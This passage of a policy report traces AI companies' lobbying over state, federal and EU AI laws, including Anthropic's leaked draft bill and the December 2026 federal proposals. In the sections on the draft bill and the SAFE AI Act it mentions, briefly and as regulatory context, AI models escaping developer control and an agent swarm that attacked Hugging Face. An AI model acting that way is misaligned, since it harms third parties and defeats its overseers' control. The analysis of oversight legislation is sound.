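A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. A ballot measure goes directly to voters, so a governor can't veto it. OpenAI planned its own measure, which largely reflected existing law. Each side specified that the measure with more "yes" votes would win, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter rules by getting more votes for its own measure, without asking anyone to vote against a child safety measure.

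The two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. Their Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control, and prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children or simulating romance with them. Common Sense Media (2026) stressed that it had written the text. Other safety groups, including Tech Oversight California, said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

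The legislature then passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It requires chatbot operators to assess risks to children, undergo independent child safety audits, set default limits on how long children can chat, and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

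On 31 August, the last day of the session, OpenAI publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1119. That was late to affect the legislature's vote, though the governor could still have vetoed the bill. OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT for Teens, with automatic safeguards and parental controls, so the company already did some of what the law would require. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists the provisions the company strongly supports, including the audits. The list leaves out the right to sue, the time limits and the alerts to parents.

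### Whether companies back frontier laws and oppose broader ones

There is some evidence that AI developers support frontier bills more readily than bills on automated decisions. In September 2025 OpenAI welcomed SB 53 while TechNet, to which it belonged, was campaigning against AB 1018. Musk supported SB 1047, a demanding frontier bill, but his company xAI sued over Colorado's law. Developers have a commercial reason to oppose the broader bills even when they are exempt, since a bank that has to explain and defend every automated rejection may buy less AI.

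But there are too many exceptions for this to be a rule. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. OpenAI supported SB 1119, and in 2024 it joined Adobe and Microsoft in backing AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content that would have reached well beyond frontier safety. Anthropic's position on AB 1018 can't be inferred from its support for SB 53, and it is not among AB 1018's listed opponents.

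A better predictor is how much a law would change what a company already does. SB 53 called for documents much like those Anthropic already published, and SB 1119 called for several safeguards OpenAI had just built. AB 2930 and Colorado's original act would have required new work from developers and thousands of their customers. The right to sue in SB 1119 fits this explanation less well, because it adds to OpenAI's legal risk. Perhaps OpenAI thought the added risk was small, since families can already sue for negligence, or judged that opposing a law named after Raine would do it more harm.

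## Federal bills and the effort to override state AI laws

A company that loses a fight over an AI law in California or New York can still ask Congress to override the law. One federal clause could undo every state law that companies have spent years opposing, amending or endorsing. Congress considered several such clauses in 2025 and 2026 but had passed none by early December 2026.

### The arguments for and against one national rule

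Supporters of preemption usually argue that fifty states could write fifty different AI laws, and that a developer selling its model nationwide would have to obey all of them. They say small companies would struggle most. If a start-up spent $50,000 in legal fees to work out what each new law requires, twenty unrelated state laws would cost it $1 million, compared with $50,000 for a single federal law.

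Supporters also argue that the federal government is better placed to judge some dangers, because it has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that a state attorney general normally lacks. They add that if developers build one model for the whole country, California's legislators can effectively set the rules for people in Ohio, who didn't elect them.

The problem with the first argument is that two different laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and California usually allows 15 days, so a developer that always reports within New York's deadline normally satisfies both. States also copy each other's laws, as New York and Illinois did with much of California's SB 53. If nineteen of the twenty laws in the example were near-copies of the first and cost $5,000 each to check, the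 start-up would pay $145,000 instead of $1 million. It would save $855,000, which is 90% of what preemption would save it.

The start-up would also be exempt from most duties in the frontier laws. The argument about small firms is much stronger for laws on automated decisions, because these could affect thousands of employers and lenders, and Colorado and California have approached them differently. Yet most of the 2026 federal proposals would have overridden frontier laws, where differences between states cause the least trouble.

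Opponents of preemption reply that three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none. They also worry that a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. A company would then need to prevail only at the federal level, and no state could fix an inadequate federal law. This objection doesn't apply to a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states add stricter ones, but such a law would be little help to a company that wants only one set of rules.

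### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill contained no federal rules to replace those laws.

LawAI, a legal research group, considers the moratorium unprecedented. It compares the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act, which forbids states to regulate airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but still lets them license pilots, decide where airports go and hold airlines liable for damaged luggage. The moratorium would have covered a far broader category of state law.

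Some critics thought it would even protect companies from ordinary lawsuits. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that the wording would block claims by people whom an AI system had injured, defrauded or discriminated against. That was probably an exaggeration, since the House text exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. But companies would certainly have argued about where the exemption ended, and a plaintiff would have had to win that argument before the court considered the facts of the case.

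Companies split over the moratorium. Lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass it, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to override state laws, though its letter didn't propose this clause. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In an opinion article in the New York Times that June, Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy, as Quartz reported. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead.

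Amodei conceded that the motivation for the moratorium was understandable, since many people feared a patchwork of inconsistent state laws, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. So Anthropic disagreed with the other companies over what Congress should offer in exchange for preemption, not over preemption in principle.

The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, after a compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed. The margin overstates how unpopular preemption was, because senators gained nothing by defending the clause once it was certain to lose. Even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it.

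### The executive order and "reverse federalism"

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. That failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws except on some subjects, including child safety.

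A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute. But a governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill now had to consider the cost of a lawsuit and the possible loss of federal money. The order did not deter New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who agreed to sign the RAISE Act eight days later. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised her decision, though the White House was trying to discourage such laws.

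OpenAI's support for such laws fits a strategy known as "reverse federalism". OpenAI encourages states to pass nearly identical laws so that they add up to a national standard that Congress can later adopt. Companies that want one national rule normally ask Congress for it first. The strategy would give any developer most of the benefit of preemption even if Congress does nothing, and the developer would avoid opposing popular state laws.

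Reverse federalism can also discourage stronger state laws, because a company can object that any such law differs from the laws other states have already passed, as OpenAI did in Massachusetts. Legislators who accept this argument give the first states to act a good deal of power over the rest, without a vote in Congress.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

By June 2026, some members of Congress were offering federal rules in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits. The draft would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

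In return, for three years states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban on enforcement would have suspended laws that California and New York had already passed. The freeze was shorter than the moratorium and also much narrower, since a rule about how an employer uses hiring software is arguably not about developing a model.

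House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of their members had helped write it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. One AI safety group thought the draft's federal rules did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

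LawAI was more favourable, calling the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI and saying it would deal with national security risks openly and lawfully. It still thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Industry responded more warmly. The Information Technology Industry Council, for example, praised the draft. OpenAI had published its conditions for preemption two days before the draft's release, and Anthropic published its own six days after. The draft came fairly close to meeting OpenAI's conditions, which asked for a "comprehensive" federal framework. It fell short of Anthropic's, which included a power to block dangerous models. Anthropic said then that no proposal before Congress included that power.

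On 23 July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

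The FRONTIER Act dropped the three-year freeze, but it would still have overridden state laws that govern frontier AI, such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. It would have left in place state laws on child safety and some other subjects. The act would also have threatened the evaluations that legislators in Trahan's state were then considering.

#### What changed over the summer

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 made Congress more interested in AI safety and less willing to trade away state laws. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce an AI safety bill. Days later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,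 2026).

On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for, at a minimum, safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter, and its signatories include groups well outside the AI field, such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte had introduced it, failed to meet at least the condition that states be allowed to go further.

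On a single day in October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. A company that disliked all these bills could reasonably expect them to fail, so it had little reason to accept a compromise when the likely alternative was none of the bills passing.

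### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Outsiders rarely see the wording that a company's lobbyists give to Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

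The spokesperson was right about the general design. Like the framework, the draft has outside evaluators, incident reports, a federal power to block models and limited preemption. But the framework left several important questions open, and the draft mostly settled them in ways that favoured developers.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
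| Grounds for blocking a model | Specified failings, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Who decides | An agency, or possibly a court | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; agencies might rate evaluators and assign them at random | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves; developers may pay them |
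| State laws | Congress overrides them only where an equally strong federal law takes over the same job | The bill overrides laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

#### The harm thresholds

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The harm also had to meet numerical thresholds, which Anthropic took from California law, and the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent.

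California's SB 53 uses the same numbers, but mainly to define which risks a developer must plan for and write about. If its threshold is a little too high, the published document is less complete. In Anthropic's draft, the threshold determines whether the government can stop a dangerous model at all, so setting it too high could lead to deaths. California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have restricted dangerous releases, set the threshold for critical harm from a cyberattack at $500 million in damage, half of Anthropic's figure.

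The word "imminent" may be an even bigger obstacle than the numbers. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage over the next year. Its expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that such an unlikely event isn't imminent. Many of the catastrophes that worry Anthropic are of this kind. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm might do 6 to 12 months later. A court might well have called that harm foreseeable, but probably not imminent.

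#### Going to court

The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model, and would have to present its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical judgement, but here a judge with no background in AI would have to resolve disputes between the government's experts and the developer's from scratch, and the developer's experts would know the model much better.

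The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't require the court to consider any harm to the public from leaving the model in use.

Anthropic could answer that the court would already have considered this harm, since it must first find an imminent risk of disaster. That is partly right, but the finding shows only that the risk passes a threshold, and the judge might still need to know by how much. Suppose blocking a model for ten days cost its developer $200 million. That would be a high price for avoiding a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage, an expected loss of $20 million, but a low one for avoiding a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. A judge who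 considered only the cost of the order couldn't tell these cases apart.

One good reason to involve courts is that an administration could otherwise punish a company it disliked, or favour a competitor, with the kind of informal power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Anthropic therefore had more reason than most companies to want judicial oversight. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would also have barred every other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim concludes that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

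#### Evaluators paid by developers

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

The provision for developers to pay evaluators attracted a lot of attention, but it was not new, since developers are also expected to pay under the framework, Illinois's audit law and the Massachusetts proposal. The more serious problem is that evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

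Anthropic had itself warned of this "evaluator shopping" in June. A ban on payment for good results doesn't solve the problem, because an evaluator paid the same fee for any finding still knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

The FRONTIER Act did better here, because it included standards and licensing for evaluators. But Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's draft, says the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in how it dealt with companies' security, automated AI research, and models that escape containment.

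#### Preemption

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much the same state laws, and both left child safety to the states. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Since it barred other federal agencies from doing so too, only the Commerce Department could have blocked a model on those grounds, through a slow and difficult process.

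The department also could not have strengthened the rules later, because the draft gave it no power to define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. This objection is especially awkward for Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year or so.

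The preemption clause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. In June the company said Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The draft took some of the weakest options in that framework and overrode state laws anyway. By August Anthropic had also called the Massachusetts proposal the strongest AI legislation in the country. The draft would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation, so Massachusetts could have lost the provision Anthropic had just praised.

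This is better evidence of a gap between a company's public and private positions than anything in a lobbying report. But the gap is smaller than some critics implied, because Anthropic's public framework had always included some preemption and mentioned the possibility of going through a court. A company that secretly wanted no regulation would not have proposed mandatory evaluations and a limited blocking power.

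#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had shared a version written as one with a few of them. He said this version left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's plan for pacing were too new to put into legal language.

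Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for that bill. In bargaining terms, this is mostly right. If Anthropic, the developer best known for wanting strict rules, opens with a modest bill, legislators will treat it as the upper limit and expect other developers to ask for less.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He compared limited preemption to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that didn't constrain state or federal regulation. Those members may well have mattered most in the summer, but the party about to win control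 of Congress had rejected preemption in June, so Anthropic may have been offering concessions to the wrong people.

Cimino defended the courts' role in blocking models but agreed that the standard could not be so high that the government never used its power to block them. He compared this power to officials' power to deal with urgent dangers at work or from chemicals. Mowshowitz pointed out that the comparison supports a stronger bill. Under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and the two sides argue about it afterwards. He thinks frontier models need at least that, because the harm from a factory accident is limited, while losing control of an AI system might be irreversible. Anthropic could meet most of this objection by copying the workplace law more closely.

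Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. The Commerce Department may have relied on those powers for its June order. If the draft left them in place, it gave Anthropic less protection from arbitrary orders than critics assumed, and it left the government with more ways to stop a model. The text included a bar on other agencies, so it needed to be clearer about how that bar fitted with the powers Cimino said would remain.

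Cimino noted that the thresholds came from California law and did not excuse companies from liability, but he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise, and he thought that compromise was out of date because the Hugging Face attack had given legislators a real example to work from instead of imaginary ones.

Mowshowitz also argues that the draft looked as it did because Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce rules against anyone. The terms on courts fit that explanation well, as does the company's treatment in June. The lack of standards for evaluators fits it less well, since independent standards would also protect Anthropic from an official who wanted to pick a hostile evaluator. Careless drafting, or a guess about what Republicans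 would accept, could explain the missing standards just as easily.

Amodei later distanced himself from the draft, reportedly saying that it went too far and that he had not read it. If he had not read it, he was not personally contradicting his essays, but Anthropic's lobbyists were asking for a major federal law that their chief executive had not checked, a month after he had called for much stronger action. Because Congress receives the lobbyists' text, that text is a better guide than an executive's essays to what a company is asking for at a given time.

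His November essay differed from the draft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the essay's position on state laws as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". That shift and Cimino's promise to rewrite the preemption clause suggest that the criticism changed Anthropic's position, though the election between the draft and the essay had also made a ceiling much less likely to pass.

### The bills of December 2026

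*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by the first week of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the two main federal proposals of June and July.

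| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Government evaluators working inside developers | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over releases | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Developers need approval before each release | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

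In June Trahan proposed suspending state laws for three years, in July she supported overriding only the frontier laws, and by December her bill would have kept stronger state laws in force. Obernolte, who had worked with her on the first two versions, had not formally joined the third, though she said they were still talking. The bill may have lost its most important Republican supporter because it no longer included preemption.

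The MONITOR Act is close to the licensing system that Sam Altman asked for in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under a law, developers would at least know what they have to show to get approval and have a basis for appealing a refusal.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, says there that it lets her state set its own safeguards. Maloy's support is one sign that Republicans are not united behind preemption, since many of them dislike federal interference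 with state law.

Government evaluators would test models before developers released them or used them internally. The test before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a developer rather than a customer. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to prove that the developer had broken a safety plan.

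The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to state limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to those limits. The Center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would let it prohibit fully automated AI research. Amodei had proposed something similar in November as one of his five principles for a law.

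Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the testing requirements would begin in September 2028. Amodei estimated that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, a period that would have ended at least a year before the requirements began. But an agency needs time to hire and train evaluators, and if it had too little, its tests would be superficial. Congress could have the simplest duties start sooner, such as reporting incidents, which state law already requires of several developers.

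#### How the companies' positions compare

The companies' published proposals suggest which parts of these bills they will dispute. OpenAI's June blueprint rules out letting a federal agency approve or block releases, but all three bills would allow some form of blocking. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued that the United States could lose its lead after a one-month delay, an objection that applies most directly to the MONITOR Act's approval requirement. Google wants an industry-funded regulator with industry representatives on its board, while the bills would put the regulator inside a government department.

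Anthropic's proposals come closest to the SAFE AI Act. Amodei's November principles include embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and the bill has versions of both. However, Anthropic has invited outside evaluators of its choosing into its offices, whereas the bill would send government staff, whom the company could not replace. If Anthropic endorsed that provision by name while the bill could still pass, it would partly repair the damage from its own draft.

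Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders also called for standards to keep people in control of AI, but sharing that goal does not mean the companies would agree on a bill.

The three proposals are unlikely to pass in their current form because unfinished bills expire when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, so a federal limit on how strict state laws can be is unlikely. Trump could veto a federal minimum that states were free to exceed, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. A developer that wants preemption now has less reason to wait for a better bill from Congress, and may gain more by asking states for matching laws, as OpenAI has done, or by relying on the White House.

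#### The SI Force

The White House's SI Force (short for "super intelligence") has told frontier developers, without a new law, to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies that signed the White House accord in September had already promised to hire an independent auditor or evaluator, but with no firm date. No state requires audits that soon, and Illinois won't require its first until 2028.

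However, a company that has hired an auditor has not yet passed an audit. Few organisations are qualified to examine a frontier model, and a company with only weeks to find one may choose whichever is available or least demanding. The deadline alone does not prevent the evaluator shopping that Bullock warned about in Anthropic's draft.

The accord is not legally binding, so it is also unclear what the SI Force could do to a company that missed the deadline. Developers may comply anyway, because they saw in June that the administration could restrict Anthropic's models without a statute, and they can't be sure it won't do so again.

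## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has a general AI law, which Congress has not managed to pass. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Companies lobbied over the draft, then over a code that explains how to comply, and then over an amendment that delayed parts of the law before they took effect.

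### Whether the maker or the user should pay

The Act classifies AI mostly by its use. It bans a few uses and sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting CVs or assessing loan applications. This works well for software with a single purpose. But a general-purpose model can sort CVs or write poems, and its maker doesn't know which a customer will choose. Legislators had to decide whether the maker should also have duties, or only the company that uses the model for a risky purpose.

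Suppose 500 companies build hiring tools on the same model. If each company has to test and document the model at a cost of €100,000, together they spend €50 million. The model's maker could do the work once for perhaps €5 million and, if it passed on the whole cost, charge each customer €10,000. Putting the duties on the maker is therefore cheaper overall. But the maker has to pay even if nobody uses its model for anything risky, and €5 million is much harder for a start-up to find than for Google.

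The choice also affects countries differently, because the biggest model makers are American and most European companies only buy models. Duties on makers would therefore cost American firms more and save many European ones money. However, France and Germany each had a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI and would also have had to pay.

Google told EU institutions that duties should apply further down the supply chain, to the businesses that use AI models, according to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Microsoft and OpenAI argued much the same. The argument is reasonable for harms that depend on how a model is used, since OpenAI can't know whether an employer ignores a hiring tool's warnings. But a customer can't correct biased training data that it never sees, so the argument is weak for flaws in the model itself.

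### What businesses wanted in 2020

Businesses did not oppose AI rules in principle. Before drafting the Act, the Commission ran a public consultation from February to June 2020 and received 1,216 responses. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, Cambridge University Press, 2024) analysed 505 of them, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who didn't identify themselves. About 40% of those 505 came from companies and business associations.

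Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The researchers averaged six answers about possible harms, such as discrimination, to measure concern, and another six about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, to measure how strict a law each respondent wanted. The table gives the averages their statistical model predicts for each group.

| Group | Concern about AI | Strictness wanted |
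|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted a milder law, but they still rated mandatory requirements above "important". Technology companies scored 4.06 on strictness and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry.

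The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and these questions didn't cover who should carry the duties. A company could sincerely rate human oversight as very important and still expect its customers to provide it. Ticking "5" also didn't commit a company to anything, so the scores may overstate how much regulation businesses would accept once they saw a draft.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper

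OpenAI first met Commission officials in June 2022. One official later complained that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September, OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper explaining what regulation it favoured. TIME magazine obtained the white paper through freedom-of-information requests, and it gives far more detail about what the company wanted than a US lobbying report would. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compares the white paper with the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. That text was only Parliament's negotiating position, so the table also includes the law as adopted.

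| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | The Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Not high-risk by default, but makers of "foundation models" must assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted material | Not high-risk by default, but makers have documentation and copyright duties, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks |
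| Drop a clause that would make AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for a human's, and rely on labelling | Clause dropped | No such clause; makers must mark AI-generated content |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exemption for systems that don't materially affect a decision | Similar exemption |

OpenAI also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment. The Act doesn't require official approval before a company releases or updates a general-purpose model, so OpenAI largely avoided that delay.

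OpenAI got most of what it asked for, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI was not solely responsible. It lost on the larger question of whether a model's maker should have duties regardless of what its customers do. The white paper attributed risk to how people use a model, but the Act imposes such duties on makers. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the late addition of a separate category for foundation models, which suggests that by 2023 it accepted some duties of this kind.

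TIME published the story a month after Altman had asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. The two requests do not necessarily conflict, since a company could want strict rules for future models that might be dangerous and light ones for GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model when it wrote the paper. OpenAI's spokesperson said that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a lot since then.

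The white paper described OpenAI's safety measures at length and called the company's approach "industry-leading", but seemed to offer these measures as a reason for lighter regulation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, pointed out that companies object when legislators propose making such measures the legal minimum. A legal minimum would have required little change from OpenAI if it already did these things, and it would have bound its competitors.

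In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat, which was never very believable because pulling out would have left a large market to OpenAI's rivals.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the compromise of December 2023

After Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, companies lobbied the national governments, which still had to agree. Two small European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, seem to have lobbied most effectively. The fullest account is by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

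Mistral started in April 2023 and had only 22 employees, but within about two months it had met the head of the Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had said "we need more regulation" in 2022 as French minister for digital affairs. In 2023 he helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies called the draft Act a threat to Europe's competitiveness.

Aleph Alpha met with German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government took up that position, and France and Italy also resisted strict duties on model makers.

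Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, attended a dinner with President Macron. He wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but Polu may have overstated his influence, and he didn't say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. They removed most of the duties that Parliament wanted for every foundation model, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept mainly transparency rules. Only models above a computing threshold, which the Act sets at 10²⁵ FLOP, would face heavier duties. Anthropic used the same figure in its own framework two years later. According to the Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024.

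Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable". Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine", although it did regulate models, which his company had opposed. Both were satisfied because the threshold exempted their models from the heavier duties, which applied to OpenAI instead.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that large American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the talks on the Act, when Mistral was making their case. But Mistral had strong reasons of its own to lobby, and the deal it welcomed put the heaviest duties on OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion. Microsoft may therefore not have arranged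 Mistral's lobbying, even if it was glad of the help.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had 13 independent experts draw up a code that explains how to meet them. The code came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The first covers model documentation, the second covers copyright, and the third covers safety and security and applies only to the most advanced models.

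Companies also lobbied on the code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report by Corporate Europe Observatory that accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code. The US government has no vote in the Council, but its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object on behalf of American developers.

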